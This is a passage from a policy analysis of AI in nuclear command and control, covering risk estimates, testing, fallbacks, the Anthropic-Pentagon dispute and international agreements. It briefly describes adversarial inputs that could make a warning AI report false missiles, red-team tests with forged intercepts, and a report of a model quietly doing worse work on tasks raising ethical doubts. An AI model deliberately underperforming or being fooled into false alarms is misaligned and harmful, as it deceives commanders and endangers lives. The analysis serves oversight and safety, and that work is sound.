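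| Sensors and operators both rely on the AI | 50% | 50% | 2,500 |

(In each case the AI makes one false report every ten years and leaders act on 1% of those that reach them.)

Engineers can calculate a range for the risk even if they do not know how strongly two safeguards depend on each other. If sensors miss 1% of false reports and operators independently miss 5%, both miss 1 in 2,000. If operators instead miss every false report that the sensors miss, both miss 1 in 100. The risk of an accidental launch would then lie between 5 and 100 in 10,000,000 a year. Reactor engineers recognised this problem early, and NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) has an appendix on failures of safeguards that depend on each other and how to put bounds on them.

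Safeguards can also become less independent after a system has passed its tests. *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment* (Stein, 2026) describes how this could happen to nuclear power plant safety reviewers. If they routinely see an AI's output before forming their own judgement, the way they review changes too gradually for them to notice easily. Automation bias of this kind could raise the operators' miss rate from 5% towards 50% while the software and the official risk estimate stayed the same.

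The main protection is to use safeguards that work in different ways. Saltini's *AI and nuclear command, control and communications* (2023) reports that experts from five nuclear powers, after working through simulated crises, stressed the value of separate early warning systems that do not all rely on the same AI data. The American Nuclear Society's *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* reports that experts have suggested a similar approach for civil nuclear power, checking an AI's output against rule-based software or physics models. A missile-warning centre could likewise use a simple program to check whether a reported track is physically possible.

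### What testing can prove

No country could wait long enough to confirm that it met the limit. If accidental launches occur at random at an average rate of *r* a year, the chance of seeing none in *T* years is e^(−*rT*). To be 95% confident that the true rate is below *r*, a country needs this chance to be at most 5%, which takes at least (ln 20)/*r*, or about 3/*r*, years without an accidental launch. For a limit of 1 in 10,000,000 a year, that is about 30 million years. By the same calculation, the roughly 80 years since 1945 without a known accidental nuclear launch rule out only a worldwide rate above about 1 in 27 a year.

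The NRC's safety advisers faced a milder version of this problem in 1980. They thought sabotage, earthquakes and combinations of failures would make it difficult to show with great confidence that a reactor core would melt much less often than once in 10,000 years. Saltini and Pan's example of a limit is a thousand times lower than that rate.

An event tree helps because a command can test most of the steps separately. To show with 95% confidence that operators miss fewer than 5% of false reports, the command would need 59 exercises in which they caught every one, since 0.95⁵⁹ is about 0.05. Showing that sensors miss fewer than 1% would take 299 tests without a miss. Engineers could also run the AI on decades of recorded sensor data in much less time, but those recordings contain no nuclear attack and few serious crises.

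To be hard enough, the exercises would have to present operators with false reports that the other sensors appear to confirm, because in the event tree those are the false reports that would reach them. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons* recommends testing AI with operators in conditions as close to real use as possible, for example when they are tired, distracted or under pressure.

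Nobody can put a president through 299 realistic false alarms, so the figure for leaders would be little more than an informed guess, and it could change after every election. Errors in the separate figures also multiply. If all four figures in the worked example were three times too low, the true risk would be 81 times the estimate, or about 400 times the limit, while if they were three times too high, the risk would be well within the limit.

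Saltini and Pan accept much of this criticism. They acknowledge that reactor regulators have kept some fixed requirements because performance cannot always be measured objectively, and that probabilistic risk assessment deals poorly with human error, organisations and safety culture. They would therefore keep "defence in depth", which means adding layers of protection that are very unlikely to fail together. But they point out that early reactor regulators got poor results by relying on layers alone, and they want risk estimates to guide where the layers go.

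### Attackers and software updates

Unlike a reactor pump, which fails by chance, an AI in nuclear command could be made to fail by an attacker who chooses when and how. If hackers found an input that reliably made the AI report incoming missiles, an estimate of one false report every ten years would no longer apply. The hackers could also fake the radar data at the same time. A nuclear power would rarely want its rival to believe that an attack had begun, but a terrorist group or a third country might.

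The Federation of American Scientists proposes simulated attacks on both the AI and its operators. These can show whether known techniques work and which repairs help, but not how often somebody will try such an attack or what techniques an enemy has kept secret. The event tree therefore has no reliable figure for deliberate attacks.

Test results for one version of a model may not hold after a software update. If a command adopted a new version every two months and repeated the 59 operator tests each time, it would have to plant about 350 errors a year, almost one a day. It could run fewer tests only if engineers showed that an update had not changed the relevant behaviour.

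Saltini and Pan answer that rapid change is a reason to regulate the result. A numerical limit can stay the same while the technology changes, whereas fixed rules may not keep up with new kinds of failure. This is a good argument for a stable limit, but finding out whether the latest version of a system meets that limit is no easier.

### The danger of a reassuring number

A government could announce that it met the limit and sound far more certain than its evidence allowed, as happened with the Reactor Safety Study. Officials who wanted to adopt an AI system could also choose convenient assumptions. In the worked example, assuming that operators miss 1% of false reports instead of 5% brings the risk down to the limit. Outsiders could not easily challenge the assumption, because the test results would probably be secret. Publishing a range instead of a single figure would be more honest,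 but the range might be too wide to show whether the system was safe.

Governments can also loosen a limit that becomes inconvenient. The AI Now Institute's *Fission for Algorithms* (2025) examines initiatives to build nuclear power plants faster for AI, including some that would loosen limits on acceptable risk. Governments could face similar pressure to loosen an agreed limit on accidental launches if they thought a rival was gaining an advantage from AI.

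Saltini and Pan reply that pledges of human control create false assurance too. They argue that trying to estimate the risk would be worthwhile even if countries could not do so confidently, because the attempt would show how little the pledges guarantee. That is plausible as long as officials report a failed attempt honestly. If they publish a weak estimate instead, the public may become more confident without being any safer.

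A country that has nuclear weapons already accepts some risk of an accident, whether or not it measures that risk. Some people will still object to any limit above zero, because it implies that some accidental launches are acceptable. If all nine nuclear-armed states were exactly at the limit, the chance of an accidental launch somewhere would be about 1 in 11,000 per century. Saltini and Pan concede that even the lowest achievable risk may be unacceptable.

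### Ranking uses by consequence

Other methods don't need an accident rate. In her 2023 report for the European Leadership Network, a think tank, Saltini sorted uses of AI by how much harm a failure could do. She rated equipment monitoring and staff training as low-impact, and sensor data analysis and network defence as moderate. Suggesting actions in a crisis and detecting launch preparations were high-impact, and autonomous retaliation was very high. An assessor would also consider how much the system does without supervision, how well people understand its reasoning, how often it fabricates information and how easily somebody could hack it.

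A command can use such a ranking before it has any test results, because the ranking depends mainly on what the AI would do. It is therefore good for deciding which proposals need the most scrutiny and which to reject outright. It is less useful for choosing between two designs for the same job. The categories can also mislead. Saltini ranks sensor analysis as only a moderate-impact use, but the accident in the worked example begins there.

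Saltini suggested developing the ranking into a score and using it as the basis for a moratorium on advanced models in the most dangerous roles. The moratorium would last until people could fully understand how the models reach their conclusions. Large models may never meet that condition, so it could become permanent. A year later, she and Pan criticised bans on particular types of AI for not guaranteeing a low enough risk of accidents. But officials can follow a ban without first solving a difficult statistical problem.

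Saltini (2025), in *Assessing the implications of integrating AI in nuclear decision-making systems*, proposes that an AI failure should never have catastrophic results. Engineers could test this by assuming the AI gives the worst possible answer and checking whether the remaining safeguards would prevent a catastrophe. In the worked example, each false report has a 1 in 200,000 chance of leading to a launch, so a literal reading of "never" would rule out this use of AI. A less strict version could require at least two safeguards that work without the AI.

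Civil nuclear regulators are considering similar methods for AI. Adelard's *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* (2026), written for the British nuclear industry, models risk using factors such as a system's autonomy and the consequences of its failure.

The European Leadership Network's *A Guardrails and Self-Assessment (GSA) Framework for Emerging and Disruptive Technologies* gives governments open-ended questions to ask themselves instead of scores. These include whether they have measurable signs to show when staff rely too heavily on AI, and how well backup systems would work if the AI malfunctioned. A government can answer the questions without revealing secrets, and may discover a safeguard it has forgotten. But the framework has no pass mark, so a complacent government could be satisfied with poor answers.

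The network has also explored simulation. *Using digital twins to navigate uncertainty in nuclear weapons decision-making* (Pogrebna, Paul and colleagues, 2025) proposes using digital twins, detailed computer models of real systems. Like other crisis simulations, these could mislead if the simulated leaders don't behave like real ones.

### Comparisons and limits that a command could test

Event trees are more reliable for comparing two designs than for estimating the absolute risk of either. In the worked example, letting operators rely on the AI's picture makes an accident ten times more likely. That ratio does not depend on how often the AI reports falsely, how well the sensors work or what leaders do, as long as these are the same in both designs. A command could estimate the ratio by running the same exercises with and without independent data for the operators.

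This makes Saltini and Pan's general goal, that AI should not increase the risk, easier to test than their numerical limit, if the command knows how often its current officers and software make mistakes. The command would also have to check that AI did not make accidents more likely in other ways, such as by giving leaders less time to decide.

A government that wanted an absolute limit could set one for events that happen often enough to count. If the limit were one false alert reaching the operators per month, three months without any would confirm it with 95% confidence. Confirming a limit of one false warning reaching the president per decade would take 30 years without any.

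## What each nuclear state would have to do at home

A limit on false alerts achieves little unless someone counts the alerts and can switch off the system that causes them. Each government would have to assign these duties, and could do so without waiting for its rivals. Almost all the detailed proposals are American, but the work would be much the same in Russia or Pakistan.

### Finding where AI is already in use

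A government needs an inventory of its AI systems because it can't test or remove one it doesn't know about. Isabelle Williams of the Nuclear Threat Initiative argues that managing the risk requires a better understanding of where and how AI is already being used. Strategic Command could fairly easily list the AI in its own warning and communications equipment, but the AI that shapes the information it receives from others would be much harder to list. In the earlier example of the missile trucks, the agent was helping to plan air raids, so a list of nuclear equipment would have left it out.

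To catch such tools, inspectors would have to trace information back to its origin. They could pick 50 statements from last month's nuclear warning briefings and note every point at which software translated, summarised or ranked each one. They would need files from several intelligence agencies, so in the United States the order would probably have to come from the White House or Congress.

Contractors' products may also contain another company's AI model. American procurement law offers a possible precedent for identifying these models. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that some contractors may now have to identify where they use Anthropic's products in government work, directly or indirectly. A similar clause could cover any AI model in a product that feeds into nuclear work. But the finished inventory would be valuable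 to hackers, so very few people could see all of it or check that it was complete.

### Forbidden, restricted and permitted uses

The March 2026 report by the Federation of American Scientists offers five policy options for discussion: explicit limits on AI in nuclear decisions, tests designed for nuclear work, an early focus on low-risk uses with firebreaks around them, channels for sharing information, and gradual steps towards common norms. The limits would bar AI from having launch authority or unbounded autonomy in using force. Decision-support tools would have tightly defined roles, and designers would avoid systems that automatically shorten deliberation in a crisis.

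A government could turn this into three lists. The first would forbid AI from launching weapons or authenticating orders. The second would restrict its use in warning analysis and in drafting strike options, requiring separate approval for each tool. The third would permit its use in inventory tracking and fault prediction after ordinary tests. In The Cipher Brief's *Breaking Down our "Red October" Moment for AI*, a former chief AI officer of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency similarly argues for approving models use by use and opposes a general certificate that a model is safe for government.

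The restricted list is the hardest to write into law. The Senate committee's proposed ban covers only the decision to launch or detonate a weapon. The House version goes further into decision support. It would make the Pentagon write guidelines for AI "intended to support, recommend, or materially influence" operational decisions about force, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. The word "intended" leaves a gap for systems like the agent in the missile-truck example, which nobody intended to influence a nuclear decision.

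### Testing and fresh approval

The most specific plan for testing comes from the Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Command*. Five offices would write a standard method for assessing AI in nuclear command and in the upkeep of warheads:

- Strategic Command, which knows how crews would use the tools.
- The National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the warheads and already tests advanced AI models for nuclear and radiological risks.
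- DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, which has experience in attacking AI systems to find their weaknesses.
- The office of the under secretary of defence for policy, which would keep the method consistent with wider policy and international commitments.
- The office of the assistant secretary responsible for nuclear deterrence, which oversees nuclear modernisation.

The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office would then apply the method with Strategic Command. That office and DARPA would also join the Nuclear Weapons Council, as full members or on a subcommittee. The council, where defence and energy officials approve requirements for nuclear weapons, has no members who specialise in AI.

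This plan would put knowledgeable people in charge, but they would not be independent, because officials who have promised a tool on schedule have a reason to pass it. Strategic Command wants the tools. The digital office also promotes AI, and in July 2025 it awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million to integrate AI across the Pentagon, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

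The Pentagon has a separate testing office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation. The Senate committee's draft would require it to check that autonomous weapons and military AI work in realistic conditions against enemies who adapt. But Liang reports that the Pentagon's latest budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds.

Tests with hostile inputs would guard against deliberate deception. For instance, testers could plant a forged intercept among genuine ones to see whether the AI repeats it and whether a real crew then believes it. Testing the AI alone would not show whether the crew trusts it too much. Such exercises take trained officers away from their posts, and a nuclear command has few to spare.

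A command would also have to repeat the tests whenever the system's model, data sources, permissions or instructions changed. Instructions matter because fewer than 50 words of them more than halved escalation in Elbaum and Panter's experiment. The command could run a short retest after minor changes and the full set of tests after a change of model.

This rule is easier to enforce if the command runs its own copy of the model, cut off from outside networks, and decides when to install each update. Officers will then often be using an old model, and pressure to skip the wait will be strong. The Pentagon vetted Anthropic for 18 months before clearing the company for top secret work, but took only four days to integrate a new version of Gemini.

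### Working without AI and taking it out

A fallback lets a command do the same job without AI. The Senate committee's draft would require ways to stop covered systems and return to manual control. In a warning centre, returning to manual control is harder than stopping the system. If software has replaced 30 of 40 analysts, switching it off during a crisis leaves ten people to do the work of 40. The command would have to keep enough trained staff and separate data, which would use up much of the money that AI was supposed to save. It could test the fallback by running one shift a month without AI.

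Pooled incident reports help a government find faults that are too rare for any one command to notice. Suppose a tool makes a particular dangerous error once in 1,000 uses, and each command uses it 100 times a year. One command would see the error about once a decade and might dismiss it as a fluke. Ten commands pooling their reports would see it about once a year. The Senate committee's draft would create a shared record of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.

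Officers may hide mistakes to protect their careers, and secrecy can keep a report from the engineers who could fix the fault. The national security version of Claude includes a monitor that scores the risk of each prompt, but Anthropic cannot see the scores. The Federation of American Scientists proposes trusted channels for government and AI developers to report incidents to each other. The developers' staff would need security clearances to use these channels fully.

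Each state must also give someone the power to remove a faulty system, preferably an official who did not choose it. Removal can be slow once staff depend on a model. When the Pentagon decided to drop Claude in early 2026, the model was part of Maven, a system that helps find targets. The Hans India's *Pentagon Flags Anthropic as Supply Chain Risk* reports that the Pentagon planned a six-month transition, and quotes its technology chief, Emil Michael, as saying that Claude was "not just Outlook where you could delete it from your desktop". Six months is too long if a test shows that a model misreads missile warnings. If staff had practised a fallback, a commander could switch the model off at once, before a replacement was chosen.

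### Fail-safe reviews

A government also needs someone to check that its officials carry out these duties. A fail-safe review is well suited to this. It is a comprehensive, independent and periodic check of nuclear systems for risks of accidental, mistaken or unauthorised use.

The United States completed such a review in 1992, under a commission chaired by Jeane Kirkpatrick, a former ambassador to the United Nations. Congress ordered another in the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2022, which became law in December 2021. Almost 30 years passed between the first review and the order for the second, so the reviews have hardly been periodic. Congress also wrote its instructions for the second nearly a year before ChatGPT was released.

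Williams wants every nuclear-armed country to conduct reviews that account for AI. Reviewers would examine intelligence, cyber operations, targeting and the wider information that leaders receive, as well as command and control. They would also have to check older safety assumptions that she thinks AI may have undermined.

Such a review would need people who understand both nuclear operations and advanced AI, and there are few of them. After taking a group from a training programme on AI and nuclear policy to the San Francisco area for a week, Murphy called in *Two Black Boxes* for specialists in each field to learn the basics of the other. A review every five years would also miss most generations of AI models, so a small permanent team could examine major changes as they happened and leave the full review to a larger commission.

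### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Governments that buy AI from private companies also depend on the companies' terms. Claude was the first AI system on the US military's classified network, according to Gold (2026) in *Anthropic says the Pentagon's supply chain risk label will have less business impact than feared*. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop all but two, which barred lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. It said Claude could not yet do either safely.

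On 24 February 2026 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. He said that if it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, a label usually reserved for companies tied to foreign adversaries, or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. President Trump then ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced the supply chain risk designation.

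Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had used two different laws. On 27 August the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that the government had illegally retaliated against the company for its public criticism. The judge found that the government could give no basis for believing Anthropic would sabotage its models, though she accepted that the Pentagon could choose another supplier.

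A federal appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon on 25 September, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The government had already abandoned its claim that Anthropic could alter Claude after deployment. But the majority thought it was enough that the company trained the model and could in theory send updates, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explain.

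That ruling still stands, so the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its contracts. In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) writes that the full court will probably agree, because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that had favoured the executive.

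### Should suppliers set limits?

The US government argues that elected leaders and their officials should decide how the military uses a weapon or tool, within the law. Acting attorney general Todd Blanche wrote in a post quoted by MeriTalk that "military authority and operational control" belong to them and "not a tech company". Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, adds that commanders face uncertainty if a supplier of essential AI reserves control over lawful uses.

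Missile defence illustrates the concern. According to SecurityWeek, Michael has described a case in which the United States has only 90 seconds to respond to a Chinese hypersonic missile. That would leave no time to negotiate with a supplier. In a Washington Post article reprinted by The Philadelphia Inquirer, a defence official said that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had answered a similar question by saying that the Pentagon could call and they would work it out. Anthropic called this account "patently false".

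Michael also objects to policy preferences that a company trains into a model. That worry has some basis, because OpenAI found that its model quietly did worse work on tasks that raised ethical doubts. A command would need to know before a crisis whether its model might refuse an order or carry it out badly. Thorough testing could help, whoever the supplier is.

The government is right that a company should not have a veto during an attack. But its argument is about who should set the limits, and it does not show that every lawful use is safe. If companies may not set limits, the law and the Pentagon's rules must. Those rules contain little about AI that informs a nuclear decision.

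Anthropic's limits on Claude's use would have been a weak nuclear safeguard. They did not stop Claude from analysing foreign intelligence, and that analysis could end up in a warning briefing. They were also purely contractual. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not directly see how the Pentagon used its model.

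The Pentagon also had other suppliers. The Washington Post article in The Philadelphia Inquirer cites officials as saying that Google, OpenAI and xAI had accepted "all lawful purposes" for unclassified work, and that xAI had signed a deal for classified systems too. The Federation of American Scientists proposes that AI companies voluntarily rule out giving their systems nuclear launch authority. A government would find it harder to get around a limit that all the leading companies shared, though it could still run a model whose weights are public.

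The dispute may make companies less willing to set limits. In MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*, 17 former senior officials argue that no company can keep its safety commitments if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes may lead to a blacklisting. If companies also stopped warning the Pentagon about their models' weaknesses, the loss would be serious, because they know things about those models that a buyer does not. A government could keep the final decision but require an independent test whenever a supplier says in writing that its model is unfit for a particular use.

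Countries that buy AI from abroad also face the risk that a foreign government could cut off the supply. France said in June that its domestic intelligence service would replace software from the American company Palantir with a French product, according to *This Week in Palantalk*, from the newsletter Banner and Backbone. The newsletter also notes that a country can keep its servers at home and still depend on a foreign company to write and update the software. A fallback would therefore also protect a smaller nuclear power that relies on foreign AI if a political dispute interrupted its supply.

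### Who can check a secret system?

Publishing the test results of a missile-warning system would help an enemy fool it. But if only the office that runs the system can see the results, nobody else can tell whether the tests were adequate. The usual compromise is to give a few outsiders security clearances. In the United States, the outsiders could be members of Congress and their staff, inspectors general, government auditors or a fail-safe commission.

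Lawmakers can only ask about systems they have heard of, and they need people willing to answer. In November 2026 President Trump directed federal contractors to tell the White House when Congress requests information about their government work, and to work with the White House on those requests, according to Defense Daily's *Project Meridian Activities ‘Have Been Entirely Opaque,’ Judge Says*. That could delay or discourage a contractor who wanted to report a fault in a warning tool.

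Congress has also created a committee of top Pentagon leaders to study advanced AI (DefenseScoop, *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence*, 2025). Its members would be examining their own department, and their report is due by 31 January 2027. The Institute for Law & AI notes that the committee might meet only three or four times before then and that Congress gave it no dedicated staff or budget.

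Courts are an unreliable check on military secrets, especially in wartime. In April the appeals court refused to suspend Anthropic's designation, partly because it did not want to manage how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war. Judges would probably be even more reluctant to interfere with a missile-warning system.

A government could still publish some figures safely, such as how many AI tools it uses in each category, what share it has tested since their last update, and when crews last worked without them. Inspectors with security clearance could verify the figures, though outsiders could not, and legislators could ask about any sudden change.

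Russia and China have no independent legislature or press to question how the military uses AI in nuclear command. In both countries, the most realistic check may be a military inspectorate that is separate from the nuclear forces and reports directly to the national leader. A leader has good reason to want one, since subordinates may hide faults. But a leader who fears a coup may not want any inspectorate to know exactly how launch orders are transmitted.

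### What would outlast an election or a crisis

A new government can quickly cancel rules that exist only as policy. President Biden's 2024 prohibition on removing humans from nuclear decisions lasted less than two years. A statute is harder to undo, but the Senate committee's proposals are in a defence bill whose future is uncertain, according to The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026). Democrats, who will control both chambers from January 2027, have promised intense oversight of the Pentagon. Congress can require an office to test AI, but the office also needs money and staff every year.

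A crisis puts different duties at risk. The table gives a rough judgement of how each would hold up.

| Duty | After a change of government | In a crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory | Lasts if a law requires regular updates | Goes out of date as staff adopt new tools |
| List of uses | Lasts if it is in law | Bans on launch probably hold; restricted uses spread |
| Testing and re-approval | Weakens if funding falls | Likely to be skipped |
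| Fallback | Equipment lasts, but skills fade | Works if crews have practised |
| Incident reporting | Lasts if officers trust it | Reports arrive late but still help afterwards |
| Power to remove | Depends on who holds it | Hard to use without a fallback |

Testing and re-approval are the safeguards most likely to be skipped in a crisis, because they take time and a commander may believe that a newer model will save lives. A law could forbid exceptions for launch but allow emergency exceptions for restricted uses. A named official would have to sign each exception and report it to Congress within days, and it would expire after a month.

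Maintaining the fallback is the most durable of these duties because the fallback relies on equipment and trained people already in place. It would also help if the tests had missed a fault, a supplier withdrew or an enemy disabled the AI. Its main weakness is the peacetime cost of employing extra analysts who have little to do while the AI seems to work.

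## Whether rival nuclear powers can agree and check each other

A nuclear-armed state can list its AI tools, test them and keep a fallback without its rivals' agreement. But it may stop testing if it thinks a rival is gaining an advantage by skipping the tests. Even a careful state is exposed to other countries' mistakes, since a false alarm could lead Russia to launch missiles at the United States. Agreements between rivals might reduce both dangers if each side could tell whether the other was complying.

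So far, governments have only made statements that humans should stay in control. None of these is legally binding, and they cover different things:

| Date | Who accepted it | What humans should control | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2022 | Britain, France and the United States | All actions critical to informing and carrying out a decision on nuclear use | Working paper for a treaty conference |
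| September 2024 | Britain, France, Pakistan, the United States and others | Nuclear decision-making | Blueprint from a summit on military AI |
| November 2024 | Presidents Biden and Xi | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Statement after a meeting |
| December 2025 | 118 countries, none of them nuclear-armed | Nuclear command, control and communications systems | General Assembly resolution |
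| November 2026 | Presidents Trump and Xi, according to the US treasury secretary | Military decisions made using AI | Spoken understanding |
| December 2026 | The 75 parties to the nuclear ban treaty | Nuclear weapons | Conference declaration |

### Pledges by nuclear-armed states

Britain, France and the United States made the broadest of these pledges by nuclear powers, submitting it to the 2022 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Under that treaty, most countries have renounced nuclear weapons and five recognised nuclear powers have promised to pursue disarmament. Like the American policy of the same year, the pledge covers actions that inform a decision, though Su and colleagues note that governments have not fully defined these actions.

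Biden and Xi promised less when they met in Peru, agreeing to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" but not over the assessments behind that decision. The two governments had held their first official talks on AI that May in Geneva, where Chinese officials complained about American technology restrictions, according to Pakistan Today's *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI* (2024). TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* notes that little further cooperation followed until 2026.

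India told a UN committee in October 2026 that humans should decide whether to use nuclear weapons, according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026). That leaves Russia, Israel and North Korea, which had no clear official position when Su and colleagues reviewed the nuclear-armed states in October 2025. The commander of Russia's missile forces has said that replacing a human in this decision is "currently impractical", which does not rule out doing so later.

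Another objection to such pledges comes from some governments without nuclear weapons, which fear that promising human control makes a human decision to use nuclear weapons seem legitimate. Su and colleagues report that the United States left a sentence on nuclear decisions out of its 2023 declaration on military AI because of this objection, since it wanted other countries to sign.

### The vote at the United Nations

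Mexico proposed the General Assembly's first resolution on AI in nuclear command, according to Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*. The First Committee, which handles disarmament, approved it in November 2025, and the full Assembly adopted it on 1 December by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. Six nuclear-armed states (Britain, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States) voted against it, as did Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025). The other nuclear-armed states, China, India and Pakistan, abstained.

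The UN General Assembly's resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), demands that humans keep control and oversight of nuclear command systems, including those that use AI. It urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies confirming that such systems will not start a decision on nuclear use by themselves, and to tell other countries how they put those policies into practice. It also calls for common definitions and for confidence-building measures, such as notifications or hotlines, which lower the chance of misreading a rival without requiring a treaty.

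In *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus*, Mennesson and Harjani (2026) explain why the nuclear powers withheld their support from the resolution. Britain, France and the United States complained that it ignored AI's potential benefits for nuclear command, and China gave similar reasons for abstaining. Russia thought the nuclear powers should discuss the subject among themselves before the Assembly took it up. Pakistan wanted the resolution to cover risks outside the command systems, and said it overlooked differences in how countries run those systems and how much they reveal about them.

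The resolution mentions AI's benefits only for disarmament, so its sponsors could easily meet the Western objection by adding a sentence on maintenance or early warning. If the three countries still voted against it, their real reason would probably be that they did not want the Assembly to set expectations for their nuclear forces. Mennesson and Harjani already suspect this motive. Britain and France even voted against a text that quotes their own pledge to maintain human control.

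The American government has a more basic objection to UN rules on military AI in general, which an extra sentence about maintenance would not remove. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) reports that the United States opposed a companion resolution on military AI after supporting a similar one a year earlier. American diplomats said the text could lead to a "global governance regime" with central control over the technology.

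The Assembly put AI in nuclear command on its agenda again for autumn 2026, but it is unclear whether the First Committee voted on a new text. States had already missed another chance to agree in May, when the latest review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty ended without consensus, according to Jiji Press' *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* (2026).

On 4 December 2026 the 75 parties to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons warned about AI in nuclear early warning and command, and called on nuclear-armed states to ensure human control. But the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. weapons conference, warning of AI use, urges nuclear nations* reports that all nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference. None has joined the treaty.

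### What Trump, Xi and Putin agreed

Direct talks between the largest nuclear powers moved faster in 2026. Trump and Xi agreed in May to start a government dialogue on AI. At a September summit in Washington, they agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents and to hold an AI dialogue in November. They also planned a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

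By 11 November, Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, was saying that the dialogue had begun and the two countries were establishing the channel. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a Russian state media report, also quotes him as expecting the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release. It is unclear whether officials held the formal session planned for November.

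That month the three largest nuclear powers were reportedly negotiating an agreement on AI in nuclear forces. The Russian newspaper Коммерсантъ's *SCMP узнала о переговорах Китая, России и США насчет ИИ* (2026) attributes this to unnamed sources of the South China Morning Post. But when Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November, they issued only a short declaration, which affirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The full text, Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), does not mention AI. Putin said afterwards that nobody would be forced to comply, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

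Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed, during their talks in China, that humans must always be involved in military decisions made using AI. VOA points out that no written statement from the talks includes this. If his account is accurate, the understanding covers far more decisions than the one between Biden and Xi. But requiring human involvement is weaker than requiring human control. Without published wording, the two governments may also understand the promise differently.

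The three powers also disagree about where to discuss AI. In September the American representative at the UN Security Council rejected global governance of AI, while China's called for limits and close cooperation, according to CNews' *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026). Russia sponsored its own UN resolution on AI in November but excluded military uses from it. All three, along with Britain and France, help fund a new centre on AI and security at the UN's disarmament research institute. Boston 25 News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* reports that the centre planned to open a forum on military AI in October, though the institute's head was vague about what it would do.

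### Why software is hard to verify

Older nuclear treaties limited things that inspectors could count. New START capped American and Russian long-range weapons and allowed each side 18 inspections a year. Between visits, satellites could watch the silos, bombers and submarine bases. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026 without a successor (Hilotin, 2026, *'No winners in nuclear war'*).

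Inspectors checking a limit on AI in nuclear command would have little to count. Two warning centres can look the same inside and out, even if an AI agent writes the assessments in only one. Even if inspectors find a forbidden program and watch an operator delete it, a copy may survive on another computer.

Software can also change overnight. If inspectors made 18 surprise visits a year to a warning centre that ran forbidden software on one day in ten, the chance of at least one visit falling on such a day would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or 85%. If the centre ran the software only during a three-day crisis, the chance would drop to about 14%. With a few hours' notice, operators could switch it off before they arrived, and a government in a crisis would probably not let inspectors in.

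Inspectors would also need extraordinary access. To confirm that AI does not influence warnings, they would have to trace the data from the sensors to the leader's briefing, and in doing so they would learn how to fool the sensors and which data links to cut. In the example of the missile trucks, they would also have had to search the planning files for an air campaign.

Cryptography could solve part of the secrecy problem. A hash is a short digital fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a single character of a program. A government could give its rival the hash of its approved software and later let an inspector confirm that the installed program still matches. Wehsener, Reddie and colleagues (2023), in *AI-NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context*, also suggest "zero-knowledge" reviews, which would let a government prove mathematically that its program has some property, such as giving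 the required answers on an agreed test, without revealing the program. Neither method would show that officers use only that program or that they check its output.

Wehsener and colleagues think computing power is probably the easiest part of AI to verify, because chips are physical objects whose sale and delivery governments can track. Governments could learn from this who is able to train the largest models. They would learn little about AI in nuclear command, because running a finished model takes far less computing power than training one. A few ordinary servers might be enough for a warning centre.

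### Promises a rival could partly check

Some agreements need no inspectors inside a command centre. Wehsener and colleagues sort confidence-building measures for AI into four groups: limits on its use, shared safety standards, better communication, and education and exchange of knowledge. Most can start with a statement by one official and grow into an agreement between many countries. As an example of a modest start, they cite Jack Shanahan's statement that the United States would not build an AI version of the Dead Hand.

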